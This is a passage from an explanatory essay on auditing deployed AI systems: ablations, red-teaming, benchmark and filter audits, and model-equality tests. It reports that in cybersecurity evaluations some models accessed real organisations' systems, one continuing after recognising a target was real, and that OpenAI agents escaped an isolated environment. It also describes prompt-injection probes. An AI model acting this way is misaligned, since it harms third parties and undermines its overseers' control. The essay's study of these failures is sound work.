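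OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar experiment in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official wrapper discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own version kept the reasoning and summarised the history, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

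Discarding a model's reasoning works well only if the model can choose its next move from the visible record, and deleting old messages works well only if early discoveries no longer matter. Neither assumption seems suited to a game where the player learns the rules by experimenting. But OpenAI, which has an interest in high scores, changed both settings together and published no score for either change alone. Two more runs, each with one setting changed, would have shown which mattered.

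OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its products use. ARC Prize defends the Standard wrapper as a way to compare companies' models on equal terms, and now reports both scores. OpenAI's advice is better for auditing a product, because customers use the model in that product's wrapper. But comparing models' scores from different wrappers can be badly misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard wrapper. Astra scored 62.7% with that wrapper.

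### What removing parts singly can miss

Removing one part at a time works badly when two parts do the same job. The wrapper in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has four optional components, two of which run the same check on the agent's files. The agent can use one while drafting, and the other runs when the agent tries to finish. If an auditor removed either one alone, the other could catch the same errors, so both might look unnecessary.

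Gloaguen and colleagues found that model-written instruction files didn't help agents while a project's other documentation was available. When the researchers deleted that documentation, the same kind of file raised success by an average of 2.7% in the three combinations they tested. The files had mostly repeated what the agents could read elsewhere.

Suppose a version of the refund assistant has four parts: a prompt line that caps refunds at the order total, code that enforces the same cap, a line about tone, and a worked example. The assistant handles 98% of tasks correctly with at least one of the caps, and 60% with neither. Removing any one part leaves the result at 98%, so an auditor might delete all four, and the result would fall to 60%.

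The two-by-two test would reveal the problem if the auditor knew to pair A with B. Testing every combination of four parts takes 16 versions, and each extra part doubles the number. A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection instead. One such selection uses only the eight versions that contain an even number of parts:

| Parts present | Handled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| A and B | 98% |
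| A and C | 98% |
| A and D | 98% |
| B and C | 98% |
| B and D | 98% |
| C and D | 60% |
| All four | 98% |

The four versions with A average 98%, and the four without it average 79%, so A adds 19 points on average. B also adds 19, while C and D add nothing. To look for an interaction, the auditor compares the versions that have both A and B, or neither, (average 79%) with those that have exactly one (98%). If the effects of A and B simply added up, these averages would be equal.

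Halving the work leaves some ambiguity. Every version with both or neither of A and B also has both or neither of C and D, so the 19-point gap could come from either pair. Testing one more version, containing only C, would show which pair is responsible. It would score 60% if A and B interact, and 79% if C and D do.

The eight-version design also uses its tasks more efficiently than removing one part at a time. If an auditor divides 800 runs equally among the full system and four versions that each lack one part, each part's effect is measured by comparing 160 runs with 160. With the eight-version design, the auditor can compare 400 runs with 400 for every part.

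When a system has many parts, auditors may have to leave interactions between them for later. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 candidate prompt components using 21 prompt versions, instead of the 32,768 needed to test every combination. Its analysis estimates an effect for each component, so it suits a first search for components worth studying together.

How much interactions matter in practice is less clear. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On a set of mathematics problems, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 24% right with all five components and 42% without planning, so removing one component was enough to find the harmful one. On questions that require combining several facts, adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score by 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale but raised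 a larger model's by the same amount.

Yet a formula that added up the five separate effects accounted for 92% of the variation in the small model's scores on those questions. Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently. That seems too optimistic, because much of the variation came from one component, tools. The average score was 0.20 with tools and 0.04 without them, and a difference that large could hide interactions among the other four components.

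Liu's results also show that picking the best combination from a single run is risky. Tools alone scored 0.284 in one run, the highest of the combinations with tools, but averaged 0.233 over ten runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the most capable model in the study, the combinations tested scored almost the same.

### Moving rules from prompts into code

If a model follows an instruction in its prompt only some of the time, an obvious remedy is to enforce the rule in code. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, tested this with an assistant that writes briefings on Korean companies. The assistant must not recommend buying or selling shares, or reveal internal records. In the normal version, code checks each answer and replaces an invalid one with text from a template. The second version removed this check but kept the instructions in the prompt. In the third, a separate filter could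 pass, redact or refuse the answer. Each version used Claude Sonnet 4 and answered the same 40 questions three times.

| | Violations that reached the reader | Ordinary questions refused (of 90 runs) | Adversarial questions blocked (of 30 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and code gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt only | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt and separate filter | 0 | 4 | 28 |

All 30 violations came from the ten adversarial questions, which were built from two templates. One asked for a buy or sell opinion with a target price, and the other asked for internal records. Ahn and Kim's significance test (p < 0.001) treats the 30 runs as separate evidence. Counting each question once gives p ≈ 0.002, still convincing, but counting each template once gives p = 0.5. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the prompt fails against these two requests, but little evidence about other rules. The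 prompt alone produced no violations on the 30 ordinary questions, although a sample that small can't exclude a failure rate of nearly 10%.

The advantage over the separate filter is less certain. Ahn and Kim count all 32 blocked answers as lost usefulness, but a company may want the system to refuse to hand over internal records. On ordinary questions the difference was 4 refusals in 90 runs, which could be chance (p = 0.13). The prompt-only version also gets a perfect usefulness score, even for its 30 violations, so the score can't be a measure of good answers.

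Ahn and Kim also did the reverse experiment, keeping the gate and swapping the model. Across models from three companies, the rules that code enforced held in all 270 runs, but 72 of those runs missed at least one requirement that depended on the model's writing. This is a good reason for a company that changes models often to enforce its most important rules in code.

But code contains assumptions too. The ARC-AGI-3 wrapper deleted old messages in code, and the refund assistant loses saved preferences because a form is missing a field. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a review-checking program that had a different number of rules than its header stated. Moving a rule into code makes the system apply it consistently, even when the premise behind it is false, whereas a model that reads an outdated instruction beside a contradictory order record might notice the conflict.

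Code is easier to test, however. Ahn and Kim took one valid run and made seven altered copies, each with a single fault, such as the wrong company or a broken link. In every copy, the check meant to catch the fault did so. This confirms that the checks respond to the faults their designers thought of.

Rules that code can check against reliable data, such as a cap on refunds, are probably the best ones to move into code. But if code that rejects any refund larger than the order total compares only the numbers, it will still approve the Toronto customer's refund in the wrong currency, because 40 is not more than 40. Catching this error requires a test in which the amounts match but the currencies differ.

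## Red-teaming the whole system

An ablation exposes a hidden assumption only if the test tasks include a case in which the assumption is false. Red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses, can supply such cases. Red-teaming a model involves sending it difficult prompts and judging its replies. When testing a whole system, red-teamers can also interfere between its parts, for instance by changing what a tool returns. They judge what the system did, so a polite and accurate reply still counts as a failure if a refund went to the wrong card.

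People use the term "red-teaming" loosely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed how the industry used it and found significant questions about what it means. They warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A red team can avoid some of this vagueness by writing down, before each test, which premise the test violates and what result would count as a failure.

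### From a list of parts to a list of cases

The team starts by listing the system's parts and its trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where something the owner doesn't fully control, such as a customer's message or another company's database, passes data to a part that acts on it. Handoffs between the owner's own parts belong on the list too. For each handoff, the team writes down what the receiving part presumes and builds a case in which that is false. For the refund assistant, the list might include these:

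| Handoff | Premise | Case that violates it | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to input filter | Messages are in English | The same request in French | The same treatment as in English |
| Order service to model | An empty result means there is no such order | An empty result for a real order | The assistant passes the case to a person |
| Summariser to model | The summary keeps whatever later steps need | A long conversation after the customer saves a preference | The refund follows the preference |
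| Model to refund tool | The amount is in the order's currency | An order for 40 Canadian dollars | A refund in Canadian dollars, or none yet |

None of these cases needs an attacker, so a team that thinks only about fraudsters could miss them all.

Suppose the shop keeps Canadian orders in a separate database, which the order service doesn't search. A customer in Toronto gives a valid order number, and the service returns an empty list. It would also return an empty list for a mistyped number, and the wrapper might substitute one when the service times out. The model can't determine from its input which of these happened, and it may tell the customer that her order doesn't exist.

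To test this, the team sets up a copy of the assistant with an invented order and a payment account that moves no real money. The team replaces the order service with a stand-in and runs the same conversation with three results: the correct record, an explicit error message and an empty list. Suppose the assistant denies that the order exists in 14 of 20 runs with the empty list, and in no runs with the other two results. Only the result differed, so the empty list caused the denials. The shop could change the code to return "not found in the US database" and repeat the test. But even if all 20 new runs succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 successful runs.

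Testing the model alone could easily miss this fault. A tester might type "The order service found no Canadian records" into the prompt, but the real service never sends such a helpful sentence. The stand-in can also return a message that is more helpful than the real one, so the team should copy the form of an empty result from the real service.

### Microsoft's hundred products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team tests systems as well as models. When planning a test, the team considers both attackers and ordinary users who might run into a failure by accident.

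Microsoft's account of its red teaming covers 80 operations since 2021, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%. About three quarters of the products were not bare models. These shares describe what the team tested, so they can't show which layer had the most faults.

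The listing for a talk about the same work, BlueHat India's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), says that prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that a model will read, "gets all the attention", but that traditional security failures were still the leading problem. One example was credentials in a copilot's source code, which are safe only if no outsider sees that code. That ranking is a judgement without published counts, and it predates most of today's agents. The listing also says that language models can help red teams cover more ground, and later tools have relied heavily on these models.

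### Matching the test to the layer

One such tool is AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source framework from the Chinese company Tencent. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into four layers and argue that a flaw in each layer requires a different kind of evidence.

| Layer | Example of a flaw | How the framework looks for it | What limits false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
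| Infrastructure | A model server that anyone can use without logging in | Fixed rules applied to the server's responses | Labels for the strength of the evidence |
| Tools and add-ons | A tool whose description doesn't match its code | A language model reads the code or calls the tool | Lists of what not to report, and a review stage |
| Agent behaviour | An agent that shows one customer another's orders | A language model holds a conversation with the agent | Planted markers |
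| Model | A model that complies with requests it should refuse | Thousands of prompts, altered in many ways | A judge model assesses each reply |

In the infrastructure layer, a finding is "verified" if the scanner retrieved the exposed content, "version-based" if a public advisory lists the software's version as affected, and "inferred" if the scanner only recognised the software. Of the 1,443 vulnerability rules, 87 specify no version. The scanner also reports an advisory when it can't determine the software's version, so anyone who ignores the labels may mistake a guess for a confirmed flaw.

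Yang and colleagues at Tencent say that language models' main weakness as auditors is over-reporting, so much of their guidance for the tool layer is about what not to report. When the auditor calls a live tool, it must base its finding on the tool's response, because its own request is hostile by design and proves nothing. To test agent behaviour, the tester can put a harmless instruction in a document, such as to end the reply with a particular code word. If the code word appears, the agent has obeyed the document. It is harder to judge whether an agent has shown someone data they shouldn't see, because the tester needs to know who is allowed to see what.

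Some of these limits would exclude the faults in the refund assistant. The tool auditor reports only flaws that an attacker can trigger over a network, so it would ignore the ambiguous empty list. The behaviour tester stops looking for a type of flaw once it has confirmed one instance. This saves money, but the number of findings is then not a count of the flaws. The tester also sends at most one light probe for an ability that its initial survey suggests the agent lacks, so it will barely examine that ability if the survey is wrong.

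The paper reports detection rates only for the part that scans skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. The researchers ran this scanner with nine language models on a benchmark they also built. The published rates imply that about 70% of the packages in the test were unsafe. The share is probably much lower in a real marketplace, which would make a larger proportion of the warnings false. The last column below applies the same rates to an illustrative case in which 2% of packages are unsafe.

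| Model used by the scanner | Unsafe packages found | Safe packages flagged | Correct warnings in the benchmark | Correct warnings if 2% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 6.6% | 97% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 1.2% | 99% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0% | 18.7% | 93% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the benchmark's combined score. Gemini 3.5 Flash might be the better choice for a marketplace with few unsafe packages, because reviewers would have far fewer false alarms to check, although it would miss more unsafe packages.

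The framework itself has assumptions written into it. Its infrastructure scanner treats "latest" as newer than any numbered version. If somebody installed the "latest" version a year ago and never updated it, a rule that flags versions older than a certain fix won't flag it. The scanner also treats 1.0.0rc1, a trial release, as 1.0.0, so it would miss a flaw fixed between the two. These shortcuts may be sensible, but a clean scan result depends on them.

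### A test with an open connection

A false premise in test software can also do damage outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a case involving Irregular, a company that builds and helps run security tests for AI developers. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must retrieve secret information from another machine. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Across six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious incident, which spanned four of the runs, a model obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

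The mistaken premise was that the models could reach nothing real. Somebody had stated it as fact, in the right place, but nobody had verified it. Other choices depended on this premise too, and would have been much safer on a sealed network. The prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the secret, and one fictional company shared its name with a real website. Anthropic also ran the tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for public models, to measure what the models could do.

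Both companies assumed that the test environment had no internet access. Anthropic wrote this into the prompt, Irregular supplied the environment, and Anthropic writes that neither knew about the open connection. It attributes the problem to a misunderstanding between them but doesn't explain what each had understood. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that some test environments have limited internet access by design, to imitate real conditions. If so, "no internet access" would have been true of some environments and false of others, and that difference is easy to miss when one company writes the prompt and another configures the machines. Each company could also assume that the other had checked.

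The models also acted on the premise, but they responded differently to evidence against it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued. An internal research model stopped when it found that its target had no connection to the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted in its written reasoning that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. The model had plausibly learned from older training data to expect an earlier year, and this assumption helped keep it from rejecting the written premise. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison of the models.

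The earliest incidents date from April, and nobody noticed them until late July. Anthropic lists several checks that could have helped: testing every route to the internet before the exercises began, monitoring the logs as they ran, and reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly. No complaint prompted an investigation, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity. The transcripts may also have been easy to misread, because these exercises often include realistic details, so a real company's system can look like a fictional one.

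Anthropic discovered the problem because OpenAI disclosed a different failure on 21 July. OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next. The fault had gone unnoticed for about three months before this search.

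The review covered 141,006 runs, so about one in 23,500 ended in unauthorised access. This rate doesn't measure how often the premise was false, because a model with an open connection might never have used it, or might have used it without entering anyone's system, and neither run would count as an incident.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A sealed network would have prevented all three. But Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, and sealing the network wouldn't change that behaviour. Anthropic also thinks the models probably wouldn't have used the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. It could test this by repeating the exercises on a sealed network with an imitation internet, changing only the prompt, but it reports no such experiment.

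The premise that the test machines were cut off from outside networks would have been easy to check directly. Before each run, a program on the test machine could try to contact an outside address that the testers own, and cancel the run if it gets through. It would need to try from every machine and by every route, and repeat the attempt during long runs in case a setting changes.

### The same fault at Meta and Google

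Meta and Google had used the same test partner, and their models also accessed real companies' systems.

| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the lab learned of it | 24 July, from its own review | From Irregular, by early August | End of July |
| When it became public | 30 July, in the lab's own post | 5 August, after a press report | September, after a press report |
| Organisations affected | Three, in the July disclosure | One | Three |
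| What the models did | One of three stopped on finding that the target was real | Not stated | Stopped in each case, according to Google |

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic described a shared misunderstanding, while Meta described a supplier's error. The difference affects who should have checked the connection, though either company could have.

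Google's incidents took place in May, but the company learned of them only at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Anthropic had notified Irregular on 27 July, so Anthropic's review probably led to Google's discovery as well. Google didn't think the incidents required public disclosure because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That may be a fair description of the model, which stopped, but whatever was supposed to keep the test off the internet had failed. By August the fault was public knowledge, but outsiders still didn't know that it had affected Google or three more companies.

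Outside testers can make an evaluation more independent of the lab that built the model. But if several labs use the same tester, one faulty setting can affect all their results, so agreement between those results is weaker confirmation than it seems.

TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that in September, Irregular said it had fixed all known issues on its side weeks earlier, and Google said its partner had changed its testing processes. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic has disclosed a fourth incident since the July figure. It also groups OpenAI's case with those linked to Irregular, but The Straits Times reports that in the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. Anthropic's models already had an open internet connection.

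Most of these details come from companies whose reputations are at stake. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models, and that the review would include access to all the transcripts. Meta promised a full retrospective, and Irregular promised a paper on running such tests securely.

### Auditing the test software

Few testers have time to read every transcript or inspect every test environment by hand. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent do some of this work. One agent gathers each task's instructions, environment and grading code. Another, which in the main study was Claude Code with Opus 4.7, looks for three kinds of problem:

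- The instructions leave out something that the grading requires, such as the order in which to sort records.
- The environment conflicts with the instructions. In one example, the task tells the model to inspect a project's history with git, a program that records changes to code, but git isn't installed.
- The grading rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. A test might fail a correct program because its output lacks a blank line at the end.

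To rate each problem, the auditor imagines giving only the instructions to five experienced developers and asks whether most of them could produce a solution that passes. A hard but clear task has no issue on this scale. A major issue means expertise can't make up for what is missing or wrong.

The auditor found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The share with major issues was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%). The auditor flagged major issues in 12 of the 44 tasks in an agent red-teaming benchmark and 21 of the 124 in SpuriVerse, the collection of misleading visual patterns that researchers have used to study learned shortcuts.

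Some of these flags are incorrect. When people reviewed 56 of the major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If 73% of the tasks flagged for major issues were flagged correctly, the share of tasks with such issues would be closer to 19% than 25.7%. But the reviewed findings came from only 12 benchmarks, and the auditor also misses problems. In Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the maintainers had independently proposed fixes for 21 task design issues. The auditor fully identified 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. That check used Opus 4.6 and gave the auditor recordings of agents attempting the tasks.

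On eight benchmarks, the share of tasks in which the auditor flagged major issues rose by 8.5 percentage points when it could read such recordings. With only the files, it found on average about half of the major issues that it found with the recordings. An auditor that sees agents fail might mistake an agent's error for a faulty task, but Wang and colleagues report a statistical test that counts against this explanation. People who reviewed 25 major findings that used recordings from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, fully agreed with 92% of them.

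The auditor might still have missed the fault in Anthropic's exercises. The task files would show the sentence about having no internet access, but they might not show the live connection on a partner's machine. A recording could show the connection, but the auditor's definition of an environment problem covers resources that are missing or that block the prescribed approach. An open connection does not block the approach or stop a model from solving the exercise. To catch such faults, the auditor would also need to check whether the environment allows anything the instructions say is impossible.

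## Measuring filters and services from outside

Most people who depend on a deployed model can only send it text and read the reply. They can't read its wrapper or switch parts of it off, but they can still test whether a filter treats similar messages differently and whether a service runs the model its provider claims it runs.

### Matched pairs

In matched-pair testing, an auditor sends a filter two versions of the same content that differ in one respect, such as the language, the dialect or a name, and compares how often the filter blocks each version.

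Suppose an auditor writes 200 messages containing phrases that fraudsters use, and a colleague translates them into French. The refund assistant refuses 40 of the English messages and 15 of the French ones. It refuses both versions of 9 messages, only the English version of 31, and only the French version of 6. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.00004, so a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

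Early research on dialect compared different texts instead of matched pairs, so the texts could differ in content as well as dialect. Sap and colleagues (2019), whose work Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) summarise in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem was in the labels. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data.

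Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, show how much matching test sentences across groups can change the result. They asked four language models to classify sentences built from 421 templates, varying only which of seven groups each template named. On the full test suite, all four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless text) above 95%, but GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. With matched templates, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points. Most of the original false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups.

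A different gap remained after matching. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Wang and Song then added the suite's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. This did little to change the learned pattern, as Hy4's gap for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change that could be chance. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and adding it raised Hy4's gap for them from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model cited the omission in its explanations. The test sentences were short and artificial, so the rates for real posts could differ.

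### Dialects and languages

Matching is harder for dialects, because rewriting a sentence can change more than its dialect. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 prompts for image generators in five dialects of English, which gave 23,080 pairs. They then tested three text filters:

| | Standard American | African American | Chicano | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
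| NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 8.0% |
| LatentGuard: harmful prompts caught | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service: harmful prompts caught | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 25.4% |

LatentGuard's higher rates mean that it caught more harmful prompts, which is not a false alarm, although Kim and colleagues call it over-flagging. The NSFW-T result is more worrying. To check whether the filter was reacting to any unfamiliar spelling, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until they had changed as much as the dialect versions, according to an automatic measure of similarity. The typos changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate by less than half a point.

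The pairs don't match perfectly. In the published examples, "unmade bed" becomes "unmade bed all messed up", and a jump trick described as "dynamic" becomes "sick". Words like these could raise a filter's score in any dialect. Harmless Chicano English prompts scored 0.61 on similarity to their originals, compared with 0.56 for two different prompts from the same category. The researchers found negligible changes in meaning when another model translated the prompts back into standard English, but no native speakers checked the prompts. The filter probably treats some dialects worse, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

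Sabadin and colleagues avoided machine translation by using test suites that native speakers had written or validated in eleven languages. They compared implicit hate, which contains no slurs or profanity, with harmless text that resembles hate, such as replies that quote an insult to challenge it. These are the results for the larger of two Qwen3Guard models, which companies can use as filters:

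| | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |

The filter misses most of the implicit hate in Hindi, but an audit that reported only false alarms would make it seem to treat Hindi speakers best. The model is meant to judge requests to a chatbot, so its results as a hate-speech filter may understate its usefulness. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds safety systems.

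Comparing many languages can also make chance variation look like a real difference. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter's true error rate is 10% in all ten languages and the auditor tests 100 cases in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about 9 percentage points on average by chance. Reliably detecting one language with an error rate 10 points above the rest takes about 200 cases per language. Their own implicit-hate test sets have only about 140 cases per language, but chance can't explain gaps as large as those for Arabic and Hindi.

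When auditors have no reliable labels, they can compare filters with each other. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares seven filters and guardrails on 308,308 sentences using Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that discounts chance. The discount matters because two filters that each blocked a random 2% of messages would still agree on about 96% of them. Even high agreement doesn't show that either filter is right, since both may have learned the same mistake.

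### What a threshold assumes

Many filters give each message a score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the score p is the true probability that a message is harmful, a wrongful block costs F, and a missed harmful message costs M. Blocking the message costs (1 − p)F on average and allowing it costs pM, so blocking is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

A threshold of 0.5 therefore assumes that missing a fraud and blocking an honest customer are equally bad. If missing a fraud is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 0.1.

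This calculation also assumes that a score means the same thing for everyone. Sabadin and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier on harmless text that resembles toxic text, and the typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A single threshold of 0.5 is therefore stricter in Portuguese, where it would flag the typical harmless example.

The threshold can also be wrong for a certain kind of text. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. The table shows the services' error rates on ToxiGen, a set of mostly implicit hate, and on Civil Comments, which has longer and more explicit examples.

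| | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

(OpenAI's 33.2% doesn't fit its published accuracy of 70.3% on ToxiGen, which would imply that it missed about 54%.)

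Perspective, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen. Yet it scored a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts but also raised more false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on setting thresholds. The services may have changed since 2024.

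Anyone who sets a threshold also needs to know how common harmful messages are. Suppose 1% of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them. If it also blocks 2% of harmless messages, then

share of blocks that are correct = 950 / (950 + 1,980) ≈ 32%

If the false alarm rate is 6%, the filter wrongly blocks 5,940 messages, and only about 14% of its blocks are correct. A shop might choose its threshold using standard English, where the rate is 2%, without knowing that the filter wrongly blocks 6% of harmless messages from customers who write in another dialect.

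As with Tencent's scanner for unsafe packages, a test set with too many harmful cases would hide most of this problem. If half the test messages were harmful, about 98% of the blocked messages would be harmful at the lower false alarm rate and about 94% at the higher one.

### The name "David Mayer"

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". When they asked who he was, it stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text it had shown and displayed an error, according to news coverage in the AI Incident Database. Reporters then tried other names, and 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

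OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and confirmed that it had fixed the fault, but declined to discuss the circumstances or explain why the tool had flagged the name. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that several other names still caused the error after the fix.

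A filter that blocks a name relies on two assumptions, that the name identifies one person and that it will appear only when somebody asks about that person. The first can be false because many people may share a name. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that the second can also be false when he hid "David Mayer" in faint letters in an image of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user might not have known why.

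In users' tests, text appeared and then vanished, which suggests that something separate from the model was checking its output. But the error looked the same for David Mayer, whose name OpenAI had flagged by mistake, and for the names it left blocked, perhaps deliberately. Without OpenAI's statement, outsiders could not have told a mistake from a deliberate block. They also had no list of blocked names, so they could find others only by guessing.

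### Testing which model a service runs

Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A seller might quantize the weights (store them less precisely) without telling customers, or make a mistake in the sampling settings. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks for such changes with a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of samples could plausibly come from the same distribution.

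The auditor runs the published weights as a reference, sends the same prompts to the reference and the service several times, and measures the distance between the two sets of replies. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two replies from the reference, b and b′ are two replies from the service, all to the same prompt, and E means the average. The function k counts the positions where two replies match, scaled so that a reply compared with itself scores 1.

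For example, suppose two replies from the reference match at 10% of positions on average, two replies from the service match at 12%, and one reply from each match at 9.5%. The distance is 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.03. If the reference and the service had the same distribution, the three averages would differ only by sampling noise, and the distance would be about zero. To measure the noise, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor treats the difference as statistically significant.

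Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. With 25 prompts and ten replies per prompt, its median power was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written). It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. It easily detected when the model was replaced with one from another family.

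In summer 2024, they then tested 31 endpoints (each one model from one provider) that nine providers said were serving one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven endpoints differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On one set of prompts, its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was (a distance of 0.03). Each audit cost less than $1, so a small company could afford to run one on its own prompts.

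A failed test doesn't mean the service is worse. On a set of programming tasks, differences in distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. A service may also pass without being identical. Together AI had said it used quantization, yet its endpoints passed every test, so either it hadn't quantized the models in the study or the test missed the change. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

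*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It covered three providers and eight model configurations, with the official services' replies as the reference. One provider's versions of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The paper similarly warns that passing the test does not certify that a provider is serving the right model.

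### Moonshot's checks on its vendors

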